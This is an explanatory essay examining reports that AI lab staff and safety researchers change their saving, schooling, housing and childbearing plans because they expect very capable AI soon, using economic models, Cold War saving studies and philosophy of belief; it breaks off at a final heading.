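# Do AI lab staff plan their lives around the near arrival of very capable AI? The claims and the evidence

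## What is being claimed, and about whom

Since at least 2023, journalists, podcasters and essayists have reported that people who work on artificial intelligence are rearranging their lives around it. The people in these stories expect AI systems to match or beat humans at most intellectual work within years. Some have dropped out of university or changed jobs, some have stopped saving for retirement, and at least one has decided against having children. The stories often mention the year 2027 and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI).

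A typical recent example is *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), an October article in Fortune. The reason given in the rest of the headline is that he is an "AI kills all humans guy". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He told a podcast host that he does not save for retirement and that he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left.

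Stories of this kind combine four claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is that these people expect very capable AI soon. Their statements are decent evidence for that, especially if they give a date and a probability, as Soares does.

The claim about action is that they have changed their plans. The headline is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A 401(k) is a US workplace retirement account, and contributions come out of pay from the employer that runs it. Soares left Google in 2014, so his contributions to a Google 401(k) would have ended then whatever he thought about AI. The claim therefore depends on his separate remark that he does not save for retirement at all.

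A further claim is that expectations about AI caused people to change their plans. For this to be true, the belief must have come before the change, and the person must have been likely to act differently without it. The odds Soares gave in October 2026 cannot explain a choice he made around ten years earlier, so the explanation would have to rest on his views at the time. A move from Google to a nonprofit might also reduce a person's saving, whatever they believe about AI.

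The last claim, prevalence, is that many people have done this. Only a count within a known population can support it. Headlines are a poor substitute because many of them are about the same few people. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* used the plural for two people, Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who directs another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Soares's podcast remark then led to more headlines in October 2026, including Wilkins's *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). Outlets also rerun old cases. That same month a Chinese newsletter, 不懂经 (2026), in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, republished a Business Insider feature that its own author reckoned was nearly two years old.

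### Who the people are

"AI researcher" covers several groups with different jobs, incentives and levels of wealth. The claim that gets attention is about lab staff, meaning people who worked at a frontier lab when they spoke or acted, but most of the people in the stories don't fit that definition.

Business Insider's article on how six AI safety experts manage their money does not seem to include any current lab employees. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* describes four of them as running or having founded nonprofits (Soares, Adam Gleave, David Krueger and Zvi Mowshowitz), one as a professor (Roman Yampolskiy) and one as a former Google DeepMind employee (Andreas Kirsch). The earliest articles of this kind were also about people outside the labs. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) featured staff of the Center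 for AI Safety, along with an academic economist and his wife.

The views of AI safety nonprofit staff and former lab staff can differ from those of current lab staff because of who ends up in each group. People who take a job at a nonprofit that exists to prevent AI catastrophe mostly do so because they already think catastrophe is a real possibility, so we learn very little from their views about an engineer who joined OpenAI for the work or the pay. People who resign from a lab over a worry are more likely to hold it than the colleagues they leave behind, and much more likely to talk about it. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 to write and study poetry, said in his resignation letter that the "world is in peril", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

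Current lab staff have said a fair amount about what they expect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that those who develop the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes replies from two people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the risk above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These are strong public statements from people with something to lose. But none of the posts that TheWrap quotes mentions savings, housing or children. They support the claim about expectation but, apart from Coxon's decision to quit, provide no evidence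 for the other three claims.

Anonymous testimony supports the same conclusion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. This worry concerns existing systems, so it is only indirect evidence about anyone's forecasts. Also, a source "familiar with" a debate may not be an employee.

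Executives and investors need to be considered separately, because they have companies to finance and don't have to worry about saving for retirement. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders intends to sell about 3.4 million shares, for $250 million each, when the company lists on the stock market. Some executives and investors also give the same advice as Soares for the opposite reason. Elon Musk thinks saving may become unimportant because AI will make everyone rich, a view that IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports alongside Soares's.

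The best staff count for any of the labs is Anthropic's. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, citing the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026, gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Comparable counts for the other labs are harder to find. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ several thousand people, and a total of around twenty thousand for all five labs is a guess, perhaps accurate to within a factor of two. Two dozen anonymous sources would be roughly one in eight hundred of those staff. The fraction of researchers could be a good deal higher, since researchers are only part of the total, but it would still be small.

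At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, recalls that talk of superintelligence there arguably thinned out as the company kept doubling, because the newcomers came from elsewhere in the technology industry, attracted by high salaries. His recollection and Marks's remark about seniority suggest that the belief is strongest among early and senior staff, though these are only two people's impressions. Early and senior staff are also the people reporters are most likely to quote.

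### AGI, timelines and P(doom)

Three terms recur in all of this, and people use each of them loosely.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours uses a demanding definition, under which AGI has all the cognitive capabilities humans have and an employer could hire it as it would a person. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Two people who both expect very capable AI by 2030 may therefore mean quite different things.

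A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think the chance is 50%. But someone with a median of 2029 might put a 15% chance on next year and a 25% chance on some time after 2036, and that 25% could matter more than the median for a decision about a pension.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The period varies as well:

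| Person | Group | Figure | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Lab staff | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | TheWrap |
| Dario Amodei | Executive (Anthropic) | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | None given | Axios |
| Adam Gleave | Nonprofit | 15% | Catastrophe or extinction | Several decades | Mint |
| Nate Soares | Nonprofit | Over 50% | Extinction | Next ten years | Mint |
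| Roman Yampolskiy | Academic | 99.9% | Extinction, unless humanity changes course | Next hundred years | Mint |

Gleave's 15% is higher than Hubinger's 10% but is probably the more optimistic estimate, because it covers a wider range of outcomes over a longer time. The figures are also less precise than they look. Axios gives Yampolskiy's as 99.99%, which makes his chance of survival a tenth of the one in the table. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10–20%, calls such estimates a gut feeling.

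### Where 2027 came from

People cite the year 2027 mostly because of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had by then left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, so a former employee and outsiders wrote the scenario. 80,000 Hours reports that about a million people visited the web page in the first few weeks.

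The scenario follows a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 it has a system that writes code better than the best human engineers, and it runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 top engineers working at thirty times human speed. Within months the copies help build a successor that is better than any human at AI research, and progress that used to take a year takes a week. Humanity dies out in one of the two endings.

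A scenario describes one path in detail, and its dates are easy to mistake for a forecast. AI 2027 originally called its pace for 2027 "roughly our median guess" and said events could run about five times faster or slower. At the slow end, the events it places in 2027 would take until the end of 2031. In November 2025 the team clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out.

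His dates have since moved in both directions. By late 2025 he was saying around 2030. In April 2026 he and two colleagues at AI Futures published an update in which the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. In an interview later in 2026 he put his median for superintelligence at 2029, possibly moving to 2028, and said it could also take about ten years. AGI and superintelligence are different milestones, so these dates are not strictly comparable. He added that when he discusses forecasts with people at Anthropic and OpenAI, they tell him to go back to 2027 or 2028, so if he is right, some lab staff have shorter timelines than he does.

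The labs have also given official dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", its term for something close to AGI, in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it repeated in a September 2026 post on research acceleration. An automated researcher is narrower than AGI, although in *AI 2027* everything else follows from it. Neither date shows what employees believe. Managers set targets to direct work and to interest investors, and an employee can work towards March 2028 while privately expecting 2035.

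Any story about someone planning around 2027 needs a date, because the year was far enough off in April 2025 to be a reason for skipping a degree, but by late November 2026 it was weeks away.

### How lab staff are paid

Many of the life-plan claims are about money, and the structure of lab pay makes "saving" hard to define. Staff receive a salary and equity, which can be options (the right to buy shares at a preset price) or restricted stock units (a promise of the shares themselves). Both vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, typically over about four years, and people who resign normally lose whatever has not vested. While the company is private, there is no open market for its shares, so staff can mostly sell only in a tender offer, a sale to investors that the company arranges.

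Anthropic's filing shows how much money is at stake. The average exercise price of its outstanding options is $2.89, IBTimes UK reports, and holders sold at about $25.91 in an April 2026 tender offer. Someone with 10,000 vested options at the average price would have made about $230,000 before tax. At the $74 listing price that Mint uses for the founders' sales, the same options would bring in about $711,000. All outstanding options together were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June, and staff could already have exercised a little over half of that. Dividing the total by headcount gives more than $18 million each, but that average is misleading because early employees got in at much lower prices and the filing does not show who holds what. After the listing, many holders will face a lock-up. Eligible staff may transfer up to 10% of their covered securities on the first trading day and another 35%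 once the company has released its annual results for 2026.

A 401(k) is small next to the shares some lab employees hold. US law caps employee contributions at $24,500 for 2026. The account has tax advantages, and early withdrawal usually incurs a penalty, though the money is easier to access than people tend to assume. One commenter on a forum post titled *no one in my org puts money in their pension* (itself a claim about how common this is) pointed out that savers can withdraw the money in an emergency and pay the tax later, and that the accounts have some protection in bankruptcy. A lab engineer who skips the 401(k) may still have most of a fortune in shares he cannot sell. A nonprofit employee who does the same has no shares and can end up with no retirement savings at all.

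## What expecting advanced AI soon would imply for savings, work and children

People who expect advanced AI equally soon can make opposite decisions about saving. Suppose two engineers both think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. One thinks it will probably kill everyone, so she sees little point in a pension. The other thinks it will do his job for less than his salary while he still has to pay rent, so he saves as much as he can. An engineer who expects AI to make everyone rich would also see little point in a pension, which is why Musk and Soares give the same advice.

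How much someone should save depends on when they expect advanced AI, how likely their savings are to be useful to them later (call this chance q), and what they expect to earn in the meantime. The prospect of extinction lowers q. So does the prospect of abundance, if it would be shared so widely that one person's savings make no difference. Losing a job to AI takes away later earnings but doesn't change q.

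### How much less a pessimist should save

A small model shows how these two things trade off. A person has an income of 100 now and may live to a second period, when she has only her savings, s. Interest is zero, and she doesn't care less about the future just because it is later. The more she spends, the less an extra dollar is worth to her. Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly that value falls. At γ = 3, doubling her spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to an eighth.

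She should save until the last dollar is worth as much to her saved as spent. A dollar spent now is worth (100 − s)^−3. A dollar saved is worth s^−3, but only with probability q. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

s / (100 − s) = q^(1/3)

She saves 50 if she is certain that savings will matter, about 44 at even odds, 32 at one chance in ten, and 9 at one in a thousand. Her saving falls much more slowly than the probability because arriving in the second period with nothing would be terrible for her, so she saves a fair amount even if she probably won't need it.

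Most of the P(doom) figures people give in public would therefore justify only a small change in saving. If nothing else could make savings useless, Hubinger's 10% means q is 0.9, and saving falls from 50 to 49. With Soares's figure of just over 50%, it falls to about 44. Even with Yampolskiy's 99.9%, she would save 9.

These conversions are rough because q depends on when she needs the money. If there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding extinction is about 93% over the next year but about 9% over the 35 years to a distant retirement. Someone with Soares's odds therefore has almost as much reason as anyone else to keep an emergency fund, but much less reason to have a pension.

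Later earnings affect her saving more than doom does. Suppose she also expects to earn 50 in the second period. If savings are sure to matter, she now saves 25, since she has less of a gap to fill. If she then becomes convinced that AI will take those earnings, and also puts q at only 0.5, she saves 44, more than before even though she is much more pessimistic. She would save less than 25 only if q fell below 1 in 27, or about 4%. With q at 0.5 and only a 50% chance of losing the earnings if she survives, she still saves about 39.

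How far this holds depends on γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the cube root disappears and s/(100 − s) = q, so even odds give savings of 33 instead of 44.

| Chance that savings matter (q) | No later earnings, γ = 3 | No later earnings, γ = 1 | Later earnings of 50, γ = 3 | Later earnings of 50, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 33 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
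| 0.001 | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the right-hand columns are exceptions to the idea that only extreme pessimists should stop saving. At γ = 3, someone with secure later earnings of 50 stops saving when q falls to 0.125, meaning an 87.5% chance that savings will be useless. At γ = 1, she stops when that chance reaches 50%. So a person with Soares's odds could reasonably save nothing if she is fairly relaxed about risk and expects to still have a well-paid job in any future she survives. But it would be odd for someone who expects superintelligence to count on that job, because AI capable enough to threaten humanity could probably do her work.

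Reducing retirement saving in proportion to q cuts too much for someone without later earnings. At even odds, this rule of thumb would halve saving from 50 to 25, while the model gives 33 or 44.

### The same reasoning applied to interest rates

If everybody wanted to spend now, few people would lend, and borrowers would have to offer more interest. Economists usually write the relation as

r = ρ + δ + γg

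Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. δ is the yearly probability of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. As in the saving model, γ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. The higher γ is, the less a person who expects to be richer wants to save.

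The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish base a well-known argument about AI on this relation in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), counting δ as part of ρ. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and γ = 1, the real rate is 2%, close to recent rates in rich countries. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, their benchmark for AI as important as the industrial revolution, the rate would be 31%. With growth still at 1%, an extinction risk of 10% a year would make the rate 12%. Faster growth and extinction risk both raise the real rate, so if bond investors expected either one soon, real rates should already be higher.

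In the original online version of their argument, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low at the time. They argued that either very capable AI is unlikely within that period or markets are badly underestimating it. According to Christensen and Rudebusch's (2026) summary, the 2026 version of the paper keeps the central claim that the prospect of either rapid growth or rogue AI would raise long-term rates.

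Someone who expects advanced AI soon has a reason to borrow. If they think that markets are wrong and that they will soon be either rich or dead, a long loan at today's rates looks cheap. A lab employee who acted on this reasoning would have a large fixed-rate mortgage as well as a small pension.

The evidence that real interest rates rise with expected growth is decent, but the relation is not very tight. Chow and colleagues compared real rates on government bonds with professional growth forecasts across many countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Expected growth never explained more than about a quarter of the variation in rates.

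Taken literally, half a point per point means that γ is about 0.5, well below the 3 in the saving example. Chow and colleagues don't put much weight on their exact estimate, and they note that economists usually assume the equivalent of a γ between 0.5 and 5. For a person at even odds with no later earnings, this range gives savings of 20 to 47. So a critic who calls an AI researcher's saving inconsistent with his stated beliefs has to assume something about the researcher's γ, which nobody has measured.

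If growth is uncertain, the relation gains another term, −½γ² times the variance of growth, because people save more when they might end up poor. At γ = 3, raising the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 20% lowers the interest rate by about 18 percentage points, enough to cancel the effect of six points of extra expected growth. A person who thinks AI could turn out very well or very badly may want to save more because of that uncertainty alone.

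Chow and colleagues also describe two cases in which growth would not weaken the wish to save. People may care about how much they have compared with others, so they wouldn't feel richer if everyone's income rose. Or new goods worth saving for, such as life-extending treatments, may keep appearing. Extinction would still remove the reason to save in both cases.

### When capital replaces wages

The case for saving more because of AI is that capital would gain power and labour would lose it. Today a rich person who wants something difficult done has to find talented people, judge their ability and persuade them to do it, and the best often have other plans. If AI can do the work, money buys it directly, and the owner of enough computers can run as many copies of a brilliant AI researcher as she likes. Most people have only their labour to sell, and those who became rich from nothing mostly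 did so through their work, so anyone who is poor when AI replaces human workers may stay relatively poor for good. Governments may also have less reason to look after citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need.

This is a strong argument about inequality and a fair reply to people who say money won't matter after AGI. If several people or companies still trade with each other, there will be prices, and it will be better to have money than not. But the argument is weaker support for saving more, because a government that taxed even a small part of a vastly larger economy could keep everyone comfortable. Property rights might also not survive, since whoever controls the AI systems may see no reason to honour old brokerage accounts.

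High returns don't necessarily strengthen the argument for saving either. Suppose savings grow tenfold in the futures where they matter. At γ = 3 and q = 1, the person with no later earnings then saves only 18 instead of 50, because she needs to set aside less. With logarithmic utility, the return makes no difference and she still saves 50. So the argument is strongest for people who expect to lose their wages and get little help, or who care a great deal about their position relative to others. The second group includes anyone who hopes to influence what happens after AGI.

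*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by the New York University economist Caleb Maresca, models an economy in which households expect AI to replace human labour and control over the AI labour to go to those who hold wealth. Each household therefore has a reason to accumulate wealth before the change comes. If shares of AI labour are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 9.85% using forecast dates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and 16.34% using dates from the forecasting site Metaculus. If wealth has no effect on the shares, rates stay at about 3% with either set of dates.

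The race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each household saves more to get ahead, but because they all do, the shares end up the same as if none had.

Interest rates are high here because people badly want to own capital, which gives them a claim on future AI labour, and not because they see little point in saving, as in Chow and colleagues' account. They accept a lower return on capital to get that claim. A loan doesn't provide it, so they will lend only at a higher interest rate. We therefore couldn't tell from a rise in interest rates alone whether AI had led people to stop saving or to save more.

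Maresca has since reached the opposite conclusion about rates as well. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a later paper of his, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A Blockworks newsletter explains that workers in this model who live on their wages and can't buy risky assets save more because their wages are at risk. They put their savings into safe assets, which drives down the return.

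In both papers, much depends on who can own what. A lab employee with shares would be among the better-off in both models, because he already owns part of what would replace him. Staff at an AI safety nonprofit are more like the workers who have only wages.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their dates for AGI earlier. Under the simple relation, good news about AI should raise rates, not lower them.

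If we apply the simple relation with γ = 2, the average release led investors either to lower their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or to lower their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It seems strange that investors would see an impressive new AI model and conclude that growth will be slower or the extremes less likely. Maresca's later model offers a more natural explanation, as does the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving the public finances. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their results make it harder to argue that low interest rates prove investors don't take AI seriously.

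### Planning for the world where AI turns out modest

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He plans for this at work but has mostly ignored it at home. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and is raising his children for something like the world of the recent past. He used historical returns and utility prices to decide on solar panels.

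His defence is that futures with extremely capable AI mostly look either very good or very bad, and that his choices make little difference in them. If everyone ends up rich or dead, it won't matter whether he saved wisely. His decisions matter most in futures where AI turns out to be a smaller deal, perhaps comparable to the internet, so he plans for those. Card players who are losing do something similar when they assume the next card can save them and play accordingly, since nothing they do matters otherwise.

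The logic is sound but limited. Someone comparing two options can ignore any future in which both lead to the same result. For example, Kaufman can ignore extinction when choosing between two pension funds with the same fees.

But saving for a pension still has a cost. He gives up spending the money this year in every future, including the ones where the pension turns out to be useless, and he benefits only with probability q. This is the trade-off in the saving model, so we can work out how wrong it would be to ignore AI altogether. For someone with γ = 3 and no later earnings, planning only for the modest world means saving 50 when the right amount is 44 at even odds, which is a small mistake. At q = 0.1 the right amount is 32 and the mistake is large. With logarithmic utility, it is already large at even odds.

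Kaufman's argument also depends on two kinds of future being unlikely enough to neglect. In the first, people are neither rich nor dead. For example, AI might take away most office jobs over ten years while governments respond slowly. Savings, skills and debts would then matter more than they do now, and plans based on the recent past would work badly. In the second, the future is very good, but a person's wealth or health at a critical moment affects the rest of an extremely long life. Even a small chance of this could outweigh the other considerations. A lot of forecasters would disagree that the first kind is so unlikely.

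He makes exceptions himself. He would think harder about careers if his children were older, he is more willing to put off unpleasant medical treatment with long-term benefits, and he is wary of investments that lock money up, including perhaps his own solar panels. These decisions all involve large sacrifices now or are hard to undo.

Someone can sincerely expect transformative AI within five years and still have an ordinary household budget, so unchanged pension contributions are weak evidence that a person doesn't believe their own forecast.

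### Degrees, jobs, homes and children

A shortfall in retirement savings is fairly easy to correct. A 30-year-old who skips one year of the maximum 401(k) contribution loses that year's allowance and, at a real return of 5%, will have about $135,000 less at 65, but she can save more in later years. Other choices are harder to reverse, and expecting advanced AI soon affects them in different ways.

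A degree is also an investment, but it pays off only while employers want human labour. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI therefore have a reason to save more and study less. Suppose a student's last two years will cost her $60,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and the degree will raise her pay by $20,000 a year. Ignoring interest, she needs to work for six years after graduation to recover the cost. If she is sure that AI will do the work by 2029, she should leave.

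If she isn't sure, the chance that AI arrives late matters most. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that the pay advantage will be gone by the time she graduates and a 25% chance that it will last for a forty-year career. On average she can expect ten years of it, so finishing still pays, even though she thinks the degree will probably be worthless. If the 25% were 10%, she could expect only four years and should leave. Two students with the same median timeline could easily reach different decisions.

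Many universities let students take a leave of absence, so a student who takes one because she expects advanced AI soon loses a year or two if she is wrong. If she thinks important work on AI is available now but won't be in 2030, she has another reason to leave, even if the degree would keep its value.

Taking a job at a frontier lab fits almost any forecast. If wages are going to disappear, it makes sense to earn a lot quickly and hold shares in a company whose AI replaces workers. A person who fears extinction may want to work on safety where the most capable models are, though he might equally decide to have no part in building them. An engineer who expects nothing dramatic until 2050 can take the job for the salary. An employee can easily resign and lose only his unvested shares, but he can't undo whatever he did to speed up the technology.

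Vesting does make timelines relevant to how staff should value their equity. With a four-year schedule, an employee who expects money to stop mattering in two years should value about half the grant at nothing and prefer cash. One who expects wages to stop in two years but capital to remain valuable should prefer the shares, and worry about whether he will keep the job long enough to receive them.

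Buying a home combines a place to live, a large investment and a large debt, and expecting advanced AI soon affects each differently. After ten years of a 30-year loan at 5%, a borrower still owes about 81% of the original amount. The debt therefore suits someone who expects the world to end in year ten, since they would expect never to repay most of it. It is dangerous for someone who expects to lose their salary and still have to make the payments.

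It is hard to say whether AI would raise or lower the value of a house. Chow and colleagues note that land could become extremely valuable if AI can replace labour but not land. Higher interest rates would lower its price, and extinction would make it worthless. Selling a house is slow and costs several per cent of the price, so uncertainty alone is a reason to rent for a few years. Kaufman thinks he might prefer renting if he didn't already own.

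Whether to have children is the hardest decision, because having a child is irreversible and waiting can be too. A 25-year-old who is unsure what 2029 will look like can wait to find out, but a 38-year-old who waits may no longer be able to have children.

Expecting advanced AI soon can also support opposite choices about having children, more directly than it does with money. A couple who think the world may end within ten years might decide not to have a child, or they might have one soon so they don't miss being parents. If they expect AI to bring abundance, they have less reason to wait because of money worries. But they might still wait for better genetic technology, which could give children born a few years later advantages over a child born now.

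Kaufman suggests that people ask how much of their wish for a child is about the distant future, such as seeing the child grow up or having grandchildren, and how they would feel if they never became parents. A probability of doom doesn't answer either question. It also doesn't help much in judging whether a short life would be good for the child, which is the deciding question for some couples. So unless we know people's reasons, we can't infer how soon they expect advanced AI from whether they have children.

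### Whether people save less when they fear catastrophe

The discussion so far has assumed that people act consistently on their beliefs. The best historical test of that assumption is the Cold War, when many Americans thought a catastrophe was likely. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%.

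The economist Joel Slemrod had already looked for an effect on saving in the national statistics, in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986). He added a measure of how threatening the world seemed to a standard equation for private saving in the postwar United States. He used either the "doomsday clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the editors set closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely, or an index of press coverage of nuclear war. With both measures, Americans saved less when the threat was greater. Slemrod describes the effect as large and statistically significant, but doesn't regard the tests as conclusive.

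His caution is justified. The data cover one country over a few decades, and the editors moved the clock only about a dozen times in its first forty years. Anything else that changed around the same times, such as inflation or taxes, could produce the same pattern. The clock also measures the fears of a group of experts and editors, which households may not have shared. The US household saving rate fell gradually during the 1980s even though the fear of war subsided late in the decade, so other influences must have been stronger, at least in those years.

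The later study is better because it compares individuals. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with 431 respondents by Chow and colleagues' count. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. The same pattern held for changes in saving and plans for future saving. The link remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. All the respondents lived through the same inflation and national politics, so these can't explain the differences between them.

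This is still a correlation. People in financial trouble may become more anxious about everything, including war, and controls for personality only partly deal with this. Respondents also reported their own saving. In a sample of 431, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough to be statistically significant, but it would account for only around 1% of the differences between people, so a significant effect could still be too small to notice in any one household.

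Chow and colleagues also discuss these studies, but their 2023 draft wrongly says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved more. The abstracts of both papers report that fear went with lower saving. The draft correctly describes another study by Slemrod, which found that among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, those where people worried more about nuclear war tended to save less. A Grantome summary of a research grant on the subject adds that Americans had exceptionally high expectations of war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrialised world. This comparison is weak evidence because the United States differs from other countries in many other ways.

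Better evidence of causation comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. Chow and colleagues review several such studies. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected them. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

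Those are large effects, and they support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But a genetic test or a drug that visibly works is far more convincing than a forecast about AI, since informed people's forecasts differ by decades. On the other hand, expecting extinction also removes the reason to save for one's children, which people who expect to die young still have.

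Lab staff who give a P(doom) of 10% have much less reason to change their plans than someone with the Huntington's gene. In the saving model, with γ = 3 and no later earnings, they would save 49 instead of 50. A survey the size of Russett and Slemrod's would have almost no chance of detecting a difference that small, even if every respondent adjusted their saving exactly as the model predicts.

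## How to tell a held belief from rhetoric

If a sincere believer may save nearly as much as anyone else, we need other ways to tell whether people mean what they say about AI. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought of a belief as a broad set of tendencies, and speech is only one of them. A man who believes the ice is dangerously thin tells other people so, but he also skates warily, shudders, and imagines accidents.

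Some people sincerely profess a belief but don't reliably act on it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who sincerely judges that death is not bad and can recite the arguments, but still trembles on the battlefield and takes care to stay alive. Another character, Ben, reads that the bridge on his way to work has closed for a month, then drives towards it the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks it is wrong to say either that such people hold the belief or that they don't. They are in between, and an accurate description has to say what they would do in which circumstances.

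A plain yes or no may still be enough, depending on why we want to know. Suppose an engineer argues at lunch that AGI will arrive by 2029 but has never thought of changing her thirty-year plans. We can say she believes it if we want to predict what she will say on a conference panel, but not if we want to predict what she will do with her money.

Other philosophers give definite answers. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that people believe what they judge on reflection, and that automatic reactions are something else, which Gendler calls "alief". On their view, the engineer believes her forecast and has habits that don't fit it. David Hunter, by contrast, holds that conduct determines what a person believes. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "believe". For stories about changed plans, the narrower question is whether the forecast influences the person's major decisions.

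Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies to an earlier paper by Schwitzgebel with a simpler explanation, that people believe things to a degree. Someone who acts partly as if AGI were near may just think it is 30% likely. Rowbottom follows Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring degrees of belief by the bets people would take. Strength of feeling is a poor measure because, as Ramsey pointed out, nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted. Rowbottom also notes that someone can hold a belief but, for a separate reason, not act on it in one of the usual ways. A skater who thinks the ice is thin but doesn't warn the others may be a prankster who hopes to see them fall in. A lab employee who never mentions his forecast may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

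Most people who act only partly on AI forecasts probably do so because they think the forecasts might be right but aren't certain. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire this year at one in several hundred buys insurance but doesn't move out. Suppose an action costs $10 whatever happens and returns $100 if AGI arrives by 2030. It is worth taking if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. If it costs $60, the chance has to be above 60%. A person who puts the chance at 30% should take the $10 action but not the $60 one. An observer who sees only that she turned down the $60 action will think she doesn't believe her own forecast.

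Uncertainty doesn't explain every mismatch between what people say and what they do, though. Suppose a man tells colleagues that he is sure money will be worthless by 2030, but at home picks a ten-year savings bond over an instant-access account that pays the same interest. The instant-access account is at least as good for anybody and much better for him if he is right, so his choice doesn't make sense at any level of confidence in his prediction. Either he hasn't connected the prediction to his savings, as with Ben and the bridge, or he doesn't mean what he tells his colleagues.

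The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual belief from what he calls religious credence. A factual belief guides a person in every setting and gives way to contrary evidence. A religious credence guides people mainly in particular settings, such as worship, marks them as members of a group, and can survive contrary evidence. If an AI forecast were a religious credence, it would show up often at work and online but rarely in private decisions, and the date would change little in response to events. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier, which is more like a factual belief. Always expecting AGI next year looks more like a religious credence.

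### Reasons to exaggerate

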